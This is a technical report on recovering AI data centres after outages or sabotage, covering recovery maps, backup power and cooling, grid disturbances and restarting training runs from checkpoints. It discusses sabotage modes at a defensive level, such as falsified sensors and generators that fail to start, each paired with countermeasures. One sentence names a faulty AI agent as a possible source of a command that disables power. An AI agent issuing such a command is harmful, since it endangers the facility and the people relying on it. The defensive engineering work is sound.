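AWS engineers found a similar remedy, although they had no established procedure. Almost two hours after the database had recovered, they limited incoming requests and restarted some of the management servers, and 74 minutes later every lease was valid. More backlogs followed, and automatic health checks rejected healthy equipment because its network settings had not arrived yet. Engineers had to turn off the automatic failover that was removing this equipment. The whole event lasted about 14.5 hours, and the original DNS fault accounted for less than a fifth of that time.

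A recovery map should therefore specify a starting order and a limit on how much may start at once. This probably matters more for training than for web services, because all the accelerators in a training job start work together.

### A small map worked through

A hypothetical facility has two power feeds, A and B, either of which can carry the whole load (2N). It has five coolant pumps where four would do (N+1), all on one cooling control network. Its one administrator directory, a database of accounts and permissions, runs on two servers, one of them a spare. On an equipment list, all three systems look redundant.

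| Function | Recovery path | What the path needs | Who can switch it off | What it shares with the system it backs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch from feed A to feed B | Switching controls, an operator who can log in | Power engineers, directory administrators | Directory |
| Cooling | Start the spare pump | Power, control network, an operator who can log in | Cooling contractor, directory administrators | Control network, directory |
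| Administrator accounts | Restore the directory from backup | Backup server, decryption key, an operator who can log in | Directory administrators | Directory |
| Training | Load the last checkpoint | Power, cooling, storage, scheduler, an operator who can log in | Cluster administrators, directory administrators | Directory |

The mapper crosses out one item at a time and checks which paths still work. Without feed A, everything can still be restored. Without the cooling control network, nobody can start any of the five pumps from the control room, so the hall must shut down before it overheats, even though both power feeds work. Without the directory, which appears in every row of the last column, no path works, because every path needs somebody to log in.

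The map can also be used to estimate times. Suppose an intruder wipes the directory and stops the pumps. Restoring the directory takes 4 hours, cooling 1, the machines 2 and the checkpoint 1 (all assumed). Each step needs the one before it, so training returns after

4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 hours,

which just meets the eight-hour RTO used earlier as an example. But the backup server checks its log-ins against the directory. If *D* is the time until the directory works, then *D* = 4 + *D*, because the four hours of restoring can begin only once somebody can log in, and nobody can log in until the directory works. No finite number satisfies this equation. In practice somebody would eventually find another way in. If that took 12 hours, training would return after 20.

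The last column would change with measures such as pumps that a technician can start at the pump itself, separate administrators for the backups, and a few emergency accounts that work without the directory. These measures are cheaper than a third power feed, which would leave the column unchanged. The emergency accounts would need their own protection because a thief could use them too.

### Targets for each function

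A single RTO and RPO for a whole facility would be too strict for some functions and too loose for others. The targets below are assumptions for a developer that trains models and also sells inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

| Function | RTO | RPO | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 hours | 1 hour | The developer can repeat lost work |
| Inference | 15 minutes at half capacity, 4 hours in full | 5 minutes for customer records | Users may need answers immediately |
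| Research data | 3 days | 15 minutes | Some results cannot be produced again |
| Safety systems | Before the equipment they protect restarts | No loss of approved settings | A restart without them can injure people or ruin equipment |

Restoring research data can wait, but losing it may be permanent. Inference has to return quickly because customers notice an outage within minutes. It can restart from any intact copy of the model's weights, even an old one, since answering requests does not change them. For safety systems, such as fire detection and the controls that shut down overheating equipment, the order in which they return matters more than how quickly they do. Half capacity is a useful target because an operator can often reach it much sooner than full capacity. When Meta is short of capacity, it turns off minor features and delays unimportant jobs to keep core services running.

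A recovery target for one function also limits how long the functions it depends on can take to recover. Inference cannot be restored in fifteen minutes if it needs a directory that takes four hours to restore. To meet the target, the operator must either restore the directory faster or let inference run without it. The second option can work well. In the 2025 outage, AWS servers that customers had already started kept running, and only new launches failed.

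How much to spend on each target depends partly on what damage can be repaired afterwards. When Meta prepared for sudden power loss, it decided not to tolerate loss of stored data, permanent damage to a facility, or lasting effects beyond one region. It accepted brief errors and a limited number of failed racks. By this standard, research data and safety systems come first, while the priority of training and inference is open to debate.

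The case for prioritizing inference depends on who relies on it. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI systems increasingly manage critical workflows, which makes "continuity of compute" a matter of national importance. The argument is persuasive for a facility that serves hospitals or power grids but much less so for one that mostly generates advertising copy, so an operator needs to know who its customers are.

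Training can usually wait, and Uptime Institute's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) reports a perception that training sites can do without emergency power. Uptime, which advises data centre operators, expects most builders to reject that view because computing equipment costs so much more than backup power that leaving it idle is expensive. As a warning, it cites outages in early 2024 at Applied Digital, a company then serving cryptocurrency miners, that cost more than $60 million in lost production. Uptime helps build some of the highly resilient sites it describes, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its cost comparison is easy to check for any given facility.

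Since nobody knows the probability of sabotage, an operator can turn the question round and ask how likely a loss would have to be for protection to pay:

break-even chance per year = yearly cost of protection ÷ loss avoided

Suppose a protected copy of some research data costs $50,000 a year, and collecting the data again would cost $5 million. The copy pays for itself if the yearly chance of needing it exceeds 1%. Suppose also that spare equipment costing $1 million a year would shorten each training stoppage by 4 hours, on a cluster worth $100,000 an hour. The spares would save $400,000 per stoppage, so they pay for themselves only if there are more than 2.5 stoppages a year. With these assumed figures, the copy is easier to justify. This method is unsuitable where lives are at risk, and it understates the value of data that nobody could collect again.

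### Starting from losses or from threats

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts with the losses the owner considers unacceptable, whereas many security reviews start with a list of threats and add a defence against each. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who or what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur. The method also suits facilities already in operation, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

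The STPA handbook, quoted by the Eclipse Foundation, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. It advises against naming components or causes in the list of losses, so the invented facility's list would include "training stops for more than eight hours" rather than "the directory fails". A corresponding hazard is that nobody authorised to restore the facility can log in. The control model then traces commands from administrators through the directory to the breakers and pumps. An unsafe control action might be an administrator's command that disables both power feeds. The analyst asks how this could happen, and possible causes include a stolen password, a mistaken script and a faulty AI agent.

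STPA is good at finding failures in which every component does what its designers intended. Facebook's DNS servers withdrew their routes as designed, and AWS's failover followed the results of its health checks. A list of attackers or broken parts could easily have missed both failures. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) argues that security analysts should likewise look past the threat to the system structure that made the loss possible.

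*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), from an MIT workshop in March 2026, applies STPA to an AI data centre that a hostile state wants to attack. Comer and Young started from goals and losses, removed unnecessary steps and features, then defined what each controller must and must not do. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site, and it tolerates delay and intermittent service. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

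Several of these choices would make recovery harder. Without a network, a remote intruder has far fewer ways to reach the backups, but remote experts cannot help with repairs. Restricted deliveries delay spare parts, and a nearly empty building has few people to start a pump by hand. Comer and Young can accept this because their facility tolerates delay. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility with similar restrictions and acknowledges that they limit its general use, but recommends it for emergency response, where long outages would be hardest to accept. Anyone adopting such a design for that purpose should set the RTO before choosing the restrictions.

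There is little evidence that STPA outperforms a threat list in AI data centres. Comer and Young claim a speed gain of "2 days vs 2 months" without describing the comparison, and the praise in their slides comes from unnamed executives. They also say that accurate results require subject experts, and that large departures from the standard process require a facilitator, which a small operator may not be able to afford. A threat list is cheaper and more concrete, and can draw on records of real attacks such as MITRE's. But it does little to help decide which functions must return first, so for recovery it makes more sense to draw the map from losses and then check it against the threat list. MITRE's entry on deleted backups, for instance, would prompt the mapper of the invented facility to recheck the third row of the table, where the directory administrators can switch off the only means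 of restoring their own directory.

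## Backup power and cooling

Power and cooling come first in almost any starting order, because the accelerators, the storage and the administrators' computers depend on both. Their failure also leaves staff the least time to respond, since chips may become too hot to run normally less than a minute after a hall loses coolant flow.

### From the power cut to the return of the grid

When the mains voltage drops, the UPS takes over at once. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America's grids, describes the usual designs in its January 2025 *Incident Review*. A central UPS supplies 2 to 5 megawatts from a shared bank of batteries. Small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts can sit in the racks instead. A rotary UPS replaces the batteries with a flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. A failed rack unit affects far fewer machines than a failed central UPS, but thousands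 of identical rack units share the same firmware, so one bad update could disable them all.

Generators take longer because each engine has to start, reach the right speed and voltage, and synchronize with the others before a transfer switch moves the load to them. According to Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026), the company's generators take over within seconds and can run a whole data centre for days or weeks.

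The batteries only have to carry the load until the generators start, so their decline is easy to miss. Suppose new batteries last 5 minutes and the generators need 20 seconds to start. Batteries that have aged to a fifth of their capacity still last about 1 minute, which is enough for any power cut in which the generators start normally. The weakness appears only when a generator fails on its first attempt and somebody needs the other four minutes to start it by hand.

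Cooling returns more slowly than electricity. *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what*, in the cooling engineers' trade journal ACHR News, describes a modelled restart of an air-cooled hall with chillers. The model uses pessimistic assumptions throughout.

| Time after the power cut | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The first generator supplies power |
| 20 seconds | Some of the pumps and the hall's fans have power again |
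| 45 seconds | The chillers and remaining pumps have power again |
| 7 minutes 30 seconds | All chillers run at full output |
| 8 minutes 30 seconds | Water at the intended temperature reaches the hall |

Once the generators are running, fuel sets the limit. Assume that a diesel generator burns 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt facility then burns

100,000 kW × 0.27 = 27,000 litres an hour,

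so a road tanker carrying 30,000 litres would keep it going for 67 minutes, and a two-day reserve would hold about 1.3 million litres. At this size, running for weeks means an almost continuous line of tankers. A regional blackout is the worst time to arrange one, because everyone else with a generator is calling the same suppliers. Uptime Institute reports that a data centre belonging to Airbus in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during the Spanish blackout of 2025 for this reason. Operators usually respond by storing more fuel, and increasingly also by arranging emergency deliveries in advance.

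The last step is to transfer the load back to the grid. This second transfer can also fail, and making it too early can lead to a third. A battery UPS normally switches back automatically after a brief disturbance, but staff usually have to switch a rotary UPS back by hand. Operators also have to agree with the grid company on how fast to reconnect, since NERC considers the reconnection speed of large loads just as critical as the speed at which power stations change their output.

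A facility with its own power plant must also be able to start the plant without outside power (a black start) and synchronize it with the grid before reconnecting. *Resilient Design*, from the American heating and cooling engineers' society ASHRAE, recommends cybersecurity protections for the systems that perform both tasks. Operators rarely use these systems, so tampering could go unnoticed until the systems are needed.

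### Losing the coolant

In a typical liquid-cooled hall, the coolant that passes over the chips gives up its heat to a second loop of water, and pumps drive both loops. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, all the water in the loops warms together. Assume 1 megawatt of heat and 2,000 kg of water. Warming 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules, so the temperature rises by

1,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 4,186) ≈ 0.12 °C per second,

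or 20 °C in 167 seconds, which is under three minutes.

Chips overheat faster if the pumps stop, because most of the water no longer reaches them. Their heat goes only into the surrounding metal and the little coolant left in their cold plates. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates the effect for a 25 kg module that produces 5 kilowatts of heat. The module warms by about 0.4 °C a second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The paper is about data centres in space, but this calculation would be the same on Earth.

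In a call for research, ASHRAE cites tests in which fully loaded liquid-cooled servers began to throttle, or slow down to limit heat, about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow. For air-cooled servers, it gives time constants of 5 to 10 minutes. A time constant describes how quickly temperature responds, which is not quite the same as the time until throttling, so the comparison is rough. The liquid-cooled servers produced no more than 160 watts of heat each, far less than current ones, which may well throttle in under 30 seconds.

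Pumps therefore need backup power as much as servers do. A UPS that supplies only the servers keeps the source of heat running after the cooling has stopped, and the longer its batteries last, the more harm it can do. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by an engineering consultancy, describes an arrangement in which the pumps move to UPS power while the chillers wait for the generators. The water in the loops then has to absorb the heat until the chillers recover. If this takes 8.5 minutes, as in the table above, each megawatt produces 510 million joules in the meantime. Keeping the rise to 20 °C would take

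510,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 20) ≈ 6,100 kg of water,

about three times the amount assumed earlier. This somewhat overstates the need, since the chillers do part of their work before they reach full output. A tank of cold water is simple equipment, and no intruder can switch off its capacity to absorb heat, although the pumps and valves around it still need protection.

Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* covers similar advice from an ASHRAE bulletin, which recommends more thermal inertia (extra mass to absorb heat), redundant equipment that keeps coolant moving during a switchover, and plans to move computing work elsewhere before the servers throttle. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, moving work can protect the service but is too slow to protect the chips,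 whose power should be cut within seconds at most. Operators can do both for inference, because new requests can go to another site. For training, there is usually nowhere to move the work in time, so operators must choose between cutting power and risking the chips.

### Building without full backup

Some developers leave out part of this equipment for their accelerators. The best-documented example is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose the location for its reliable grid supply and could therefore forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution (two separate power connections to each machine) for its GPU accelerators. It describes the site as "capable of achieving 4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9%.

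Availability of 99.9% allows 8.8 hours without power a year, and 99.99% allows 53 minutes. Equinix advertises more than 99.9999% for its fully backed-up sites, which allows at most about 32 seconds. Microsoft's figure describes what the site can achieve, not its actual record.

Microsoft says the gains are lower costs and faster construction. It gives no amounts, but Uptime Institute says full emergency power for a campus above 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars to install, and that the engines take increasing effort to source, test and maintain.

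Microsoft does not spell out what it gives up by going without a UPS or generators. The accelerators stop whenever the grid supply fails for longer than their own power supplies can bridge, and a training run then loses time to restarting and repeating work. The number of power cuts can matter more than their total length. If each stop adds 3 hours of lost training, one 53-minute cut loses about 4 hours, while ten short cuts totaling 53 minutes lose about 31, even though the availability percentage is the same.

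Microsoft says only that the GPUs lack backup power. The pumps, storage and control servers may still have it, and protecting them would cost much less. A power cut that stops the GPUs also stops most of the heat, so cooling is a smaller problem than in a hall where a UPS keeps the GPUs running. The site also has energy storage to smooth its power demand, though Microsoft does not present this as a backup supply.

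Whether the saving is worthwhile depends largely on how much a lost minute costs. Malik, a journalist who interviewed more than three dozen power experts for a 2026 news report, gives estimates from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. If full backup costs $50 million and lasts ten years, it costs $5 million a year. At $10,000 a minute, losing 53 minutes a year costs $530,000, so the backup is a poor investment. At $100,000 a minute, the same loss costs $5.3 million, and the backup just pays for itself.

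In the lower case, a three-day cut caused by sabotage would cost 4,320 minutes × $10,000 per minute = $43.2 million. The backup would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a cut exceeded about 10% and fuel deliveries continued. Few operators would put the chance that high for one site, so leaving out the generators for training seems defensible for a commercial developer in a region with a good grid. Leaving them out is much harder to defend for inference that hospitals rely on, or for a government that fears this kind of attack.

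The industry has not settled on how much redundancy AI sites need. Uptime's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that some large AI sites were built quickly with the sparse designs of cryptocurrency mines, but that there are more recent signs of a move towards Tier III, Uptime's grade for sites that staff can maintain without shutting them down. It adds that nobody yet has a good understanding of how often these sites fail or why.

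### How backup equipment fails

There is more evidence for data centres in general. In Uptime's 2025 survey, power problems caused 45% of respondents' most recent outages with a real impact, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 people answered this question, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way and the drop may be due to chance.

Uptime's separate 2026 survey asked 129 respondents for the most common causes of their power-related outages, with up to three answers each. The top answers were failures of the UPS (39%), the switch between grid and backup (34%) and generators (28%). Donnellan and colleagues do not count the loss of grid power itself as a main cause, because they expect a data centre to survive it. Most of these outages were therefore failures of equipment meant to prevent them. If a saboteur stopped a generator from starting, it would look like one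 of the industry's most common faults, and staff might well replace the part and throw away the evidence.

In the same 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in their significant outages. One of the ten most severe public outages that Donnellan and colleagues list for 2025 began with a procedural mistake during cooling maintenance at CyrusOne, a data centre company. The chillers failed, which disrupted trading on major financial markets for 11 hours.

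Backup equipment can also destroy what it protects. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*, a Russian news item, reports on a public register of data centre fires and power failures. Of 93 incidents since 2010, 22 involved UPS or battery rooms and 15 involved generators, but published accounts did not identify the equipment in 53. Recorded incidents rose from 8 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, with 19 so far in 2026, but there are also many more data centres than before, and the register depends on press reports. The register has since grown to 174 incidents, and only 3 of the additions date from 2024 or later, so the earlier count had missed many older ones.

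Donnellan and colleagues describe a worldwide shortage of generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems, which may be slowing repairs. A saboteur who destroys a generator may therefore disrupt a facility for longer than they could have a few years ago. Some owners now buy second-hand equipment, or substitutes from suppliers with no record in data centres, and this has reportedly contributed to several failures.

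### Wear from AI workloads

Much of this equipment was not built for the added strain of AI training. The accelerators in a training job all pause at once to exchange results, so the whole facility's power demand rises and falls with them. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a technical review, describes surges that build up in less than a thousandth of a second, sometimes faster than monitoring equipment can record. These surges of current heat the weakest points in the circuit, such as connectors and soldered joints.

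Malik collected reports of the damage. Batteries installed to smooth the swings have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Turbines have cracked, and the cranks of small gas engines have broken off. Cooling systems also malfunction or wear out early. One person who finances data centres said some of them run only about 80% of the time, rather than around the clock as assumed.

Several of the experts named in the report sell batteries, engines or power electronics that would ease the problem, and the 80% figure comes from a single unnamed person. The wear seems real, since almost all the interviewees described it and the physics is straightforward, but it is unclear how common it is.

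An operator who uses the same batteries to smooth swings in demand and to provide backup power may find them worn out when the grid fails. If demand swings once every 5 seconds (an assumed rate), the batteries must respond 17,280 times a day, while batteries used only in power cuts may work a few times a year. Each small swing does less harm than a full discharge, but the wear accumulates. Separate batteries avoid this problem. A cheaper option is to reserve part of the charge for emergencies and measure the remaining capacity often.

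Smoothing the load at its source also helps. Microsoft describes software that gives the GPUs extra work during quiet moments, power limits that the GPUs enforce themselves, and energy storage on site. The extra work wastes electricity. It also makes the plant's generators and batteries depend on software on the computing side for protection. That software belongs on the recovery map. Few people should be allowed to change it, and there should be a hardware limit in case it fails.

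### When many data centres leave the grid together

Switching to backup power at the first sign of trouble protects a data centre's own machines, but if dozens in one region switch at once, they can disturb the grid they all need for recovery.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another voltage dip lasting about a twentieth of a second. Within a minute and a half, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load had left the grid, and most of it stayed off for hours. NERC found that the data centres' own controls had moved the load to backup power, and that no utility equipment had disconnected it. Some of these controls count disturbances and, if several occur close together, keep the site on backup until staff switch it back by hand.

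A grid has to match generation and demand at every moment, so a sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. In this case, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal before operators brought it down. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* describes the event as a near miss, and Uptime has also written that it almost led to a blackout. But NERC says that neither frequency nor voltage reached a worrying level. NERC's account is more reliable because it investigated the event, though it warns that the risk grows with the size of the load.

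A larger load transfer occurred on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another line in northern Virginia and about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. According to PJM, voltage rose when the first data centres left the grid, and the rise caused a second group, with a load of about 1,100 megawatts, to disconnect too. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and customers returned their load to the grid within half an hour, much faster than in 2024. These findings are preliminary.

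Both events began with ordinary equipment failures, and in both the grid's protection worked as designed. They are still good examples of common-cause failure, because similar controls at separate sites reacted to one fault in the same way. Two data centres a few miles apart may have separate owners, generators and staff, and still begin to depend on the same diesel suppliers in the same minute. A developer who relies on one as the standby for the other should check how both respond to a voltage dip.

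Grid operators want data centres to tolerate larger disturbances before they disconnect. The chair of PJM's operating committee said data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Owners have reason to be cautious, since a server or pump that stays connected through a bad voltage dip may fail. But tolerating harmless dips would also help owners, because each unnecessary transfer to backup power is another chance for a switch or generator to fail. US regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026. According to PJM, these will not include a minimum ride-through requirement, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

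### Sabotage and the defences against it

Power and cooling equipment can be sabotaged in a few broad ways. There is a main defence against each, though all of these defences have drawbacks or limits.

| Sabotage | Effect | Main defence | Limit of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup supply does not start | Batteries run down and the hall stops | Local manual operation | Too slow to save liquid-cooled chips |
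| A supply switches when it should not | Needless stop, or load on a supply that cannot carry it | Isolated controls | Remote experts cannot help |
| Sensors give false readings | Equipment overheats, or staff stop a healthy hall | Independent sensors and hard-wired protection | False alarms can stop the hall |
| Fuel or water cannot reach the site | Backup works until the stores are empty | Stored supplies | Space, cost and ageing fuel |

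Operators in Ukraine ended the 2015 blackout within hours by operating equipment manually on site. The same approach suits generators, because charged batteries give staff a few minutes to start them, and chillers backed by a large store of cold water. If coolant stops flowing, staff can't reach the pumps in the 30 seconds available, so an automatic system has to protect the chips. Staff can then restart the pumps without hurry.

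Isolation keeps operational technology off the office network and the internet, so a stolen office password does not give access to the breakers. The intruders in Ukraine could schedule the UPS units to switch off because they had network access to them. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises operators to work out how quickly they could separate the office and operational networks during an attack, and how they would work if the office systems were down. It also recommends monitoring both networks continuously and keeping the logs in one place, which would help distinguish sabotage from an ordinary generator fault. The advice is sensible, but the commentary offers no evidence of how well these measures work.

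Complete isolation of the plant network is becoming harder to maintain. Donnellan and colleagues find that operators are shifting their investment towards automation and controls, and the load smoothing described above links computing and plant more closely. A practical compromise is a link that lets measurements out of the plant network but no commands in. Contractors who need to change something then either come to the site or use a connection that staff open for an agreed time and close afterwards.

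Hard-wired protection is a circuit that acts without software, for example by cutting power to a rack when coolant flow stops. An intruder cannot reprogram it remotely. It can trip by mistake, as can other safety systems. The share of outages that Uptime's respondents attributed to fire suppression rose by six percentage points in a year, possibly in part because of accidental activation. Even so, risking false trips is usually better than risking overheating. For example, if a false trip stops the whole facility for 4 hours, the loss is 0.17 facility-days. If overheating ruins a tenth of the accelerators and they take 90 days to replace, the loss is 9 facility-days, equal to that from 54 false trips.

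Independent sensors make false readings easier to detect. Three sensors that report through one controller are not independent, since whoever controls it can alter all three readings. At least one should have its own wiring and its own display. Staff can also check readings against physics. Water leaving a hall should carry away about as much heat as the hall draws in electricity:

heat removed = flow × 4,186 × temperature rise.

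If cooling water flows at 24 kg a second and the load is 1 megawatt, the water should warm by about 10 °C. If the screen shows a rise of 4 °C, the water is apparently removing only 400 kilowatts, so either at least one reading is wrong or the hall is heating up. To hide the mismatch, a saboteur would have to falsify the power, flow and temperature readings consistently, which is much harder if there is a separate electricity meter.

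Stored supplies are the main protection against blocked deliveries, whether from a blockade, a strike or a false cancellation of an order. In Uptime's 2026 survey, only 65% of operators included fuel in their risk assessments. A defect in a fuel delivery affects every tank filled from it, which is a reason to test fuel on arrival and not fill every tank at once.

Water is harder to store in the necessary amounts. Evaporating 1 kg removes about 2.4 million joules, so a 100-megawatt hall cooled entirely by evaporation would need roughly 3,600 tonnes a day. A closed loop depends far less on a water supply. Microsoft says its Fairwater system loses no water to evaporation and that the first filling should last more than six years. But such a system relies on chillers, so its cooling depends more on electricity, and therefore on fuel during a power cut.

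Stored fuel also helps only while the generators are allowed to run. In March 2026, firefighters in the UAE shut off the generators at a damaged data centre. An operator should therefore agree in advance with the local fire service on which equipment firefighters would need to disconnect and who could authorise a restart.

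## Restarting a training run from checkpoints

Accelerators lose the contents of their memory in a power outage, so when power and cooling return, the training run has to continue from a checkpoint in storage. Developers do this often, because some machine fails every few hours in the largest runs. After these accidental failures, the newest checkpoint is nearly always the right one to load, but after sabotage it may not be.

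### What a checkpoint holds

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of data, the software works out in which direction to change each weight (the gradient), and a program called the optimiser makes the change. To continue as if nothing had happened, a run needs four things from its last checkpoint:

- the weights
- the optimiser's state, mainly running averages of past gradients, which determine how far each weight moves in the next step
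- the position in the training data, so that the run neither skips nor repeats a batch
- the random state, meaning the current settings of the random number generators that the training software uses, for example to shuffle data

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that saves the weights and optimiser state every 100 steps, and the data position, which takes very little space, at every step. The random state is also small. A run can resume without it, but nobody can then repeat the same stretch of training exactly to check it.

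The optimiser's state takes up most of the space in a checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing AI clusters, covers the training of a model with 102 billion parameters (weights) on 480 GPUs. Each checkpoint took up about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. A finished model usually needs no more than 2 bytes per parameter, or 204 GB for this model. A thief who only wants to use the model therefore needs about a sixth of the data that the operator needs to resume training.

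*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how the accelerators write a checkpoint together, each saving its own part. Damage to one part can make the whole checkpoint unusable.

### Replacing a failed machine

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe how the Chinese company behind TikTok gets a run going again after one failed machine has stopped it:

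1. Monitoring software checks the GPUs about every 10 seconds and the network connections every 30. Without these checks, a job typically waits about ten minutes before it registers a fault.
2. The control system removes the suspect machine. If it cannot tell which machine in a group is at fault, it removes the whole group, even though six or seven of the eight may be healthy.
3. A standby machine, which has already tested itself and installed its software, takes the empty place.
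4. The machines rebuild their connections and load the checkpoint.
5. The run repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the faulty machine. At ByteDance, the time from locating the fault to a successful restart averaged 93 seconds for the most common type of error, but over 70 minutes when a calculation had produced an invalid number.

Reconnecting can also be slow. In Meta's tests, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs, so the software seems to matter at least as much as the number of machines. The machines can load their saved state only after reconnecting, so the two delays add up.

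Engineers can resolve some failures by restarting on the same hardware. *Leto* (2026) collects published figures for the share resolved this way, which range from 22.7% in large ByteDance jobs to 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The other failures require spare machines. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of its expected cases, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so a saboteur could exhaust the pool by disabling five machines at once. The system would then have to prepare more machines from scratch, which would take longer but would not end the run. Smaller runs often have proportionally more spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes the training of an open model, reports four spares for a run on 60 machines.

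Spares can also depend on things that nobody has listed. Lablup reports that after technicians replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences. The affected machines could not join a job that needed all 60, so the automatic restarts failed for hours. In another case, the software tried 30 times to restart a job under the same conditions that had stopped it. An early start of the 60-machine job took more than eight hours because all the machines requested small pieces of data from storage at once. Repairs cut the time to under eight minutes. Tests on two to four machines had not revealed the problem, so an operator who tests restarts only on a few machines could easily discover such a bottleneck only during a real emergency.

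Machines that slow down are harder to detect than machines that fail. Lablup's operators noticed them only by comparing the speed of different training sessions. Since the whole job waits for its slowest machine, a saboteur who slowed one machine could slow the entire job without triggering a restart.

### Failure rates in large runs

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an early detailed public record of a very large training run. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, training stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours, and about 78% of the unexpected stops had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Later runs have mostly done better, although *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that lost nearly a quarter of its time before engineers adjusted the alarms, checkpointing and hardware fault detection.

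| Run | GPUs | Failures or recovery | Share of time spent on useful training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | An unexpected stop every 3.1 hours | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.3 stops a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 93 seconds to restart after locating the most common error | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
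| Beam | 6,144 | About an hour per restart | 77% overall, 92% in the last days | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The shares are only roughly comparable because each team decides which time counts as useful, but the hardware seems to have become more reliable. If each server holds eight GPUs, Llama 3's training run had about 3.8 unexpected stops a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 2.3 in Meta's later run.

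Using more GPUs can cancel out that improvement. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. To reduce this loss, they split the job into replicas, groups of machines that each train a full copy of the model on different data. When one replica fails, the others continue, and the failed one later copies the current state from a healthy replica and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the interruption to 3 minutes, and Meta puts the share of time spent training at 80%.

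The 44% may be too pessimistic. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU run, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and the old method would already achieve 80%. Lablup cites an estimate of a failure about every 30 minutes. At any of these rates, a run of this size still needs a way to recover without reloading everything from storage.

Several groups are working on faster recovery. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports swapping a replacement machine into a running job in about 30 seconds, compared with 150 seconds plus repeated work for an ordinary restart. The test used a small model on 64 machines with simulated failure times, which is far below the scale at which Meta has this problem.

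### How often to save

Saving often takes time away from training, and saving rarely means losing more work at each failure. Let *δ* be the time one save takes, *T* the interval between saves and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving uses a share *δ*/*T* of the machine time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and wastes *T*/2 of work, which is a share *T*/2*M*. The total is

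cost = *δ*/*T* + *T*/2*M*.

It is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

*T* = √(2 × *δ* × *M*).

Suppose a save takes 60 seconds and a failure occurs every 3 hours, or 10,800 seconds. The best interval between saves is then √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, about 19 minutes. At that interval, saving and repeating lost work each take about 5.3% of machine time, or 10.5% in total. If each restart takes 10 minutes, restarts take another 5.6%, whatever the interval.

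A poorly chosen save interval wastes less machine time when failures are rare. In the main phase of the training that Lablup studied, a save took about 18 seconds and failures were 56.2 hours apart, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The team saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes, about three times the best interval, and lost 2.2% of machine time instead of 1.3%. If failures came every 3 hours and saves took 60 seconds, an interval three times too long would waste about 17.6% of machine time instead of 10.5%.

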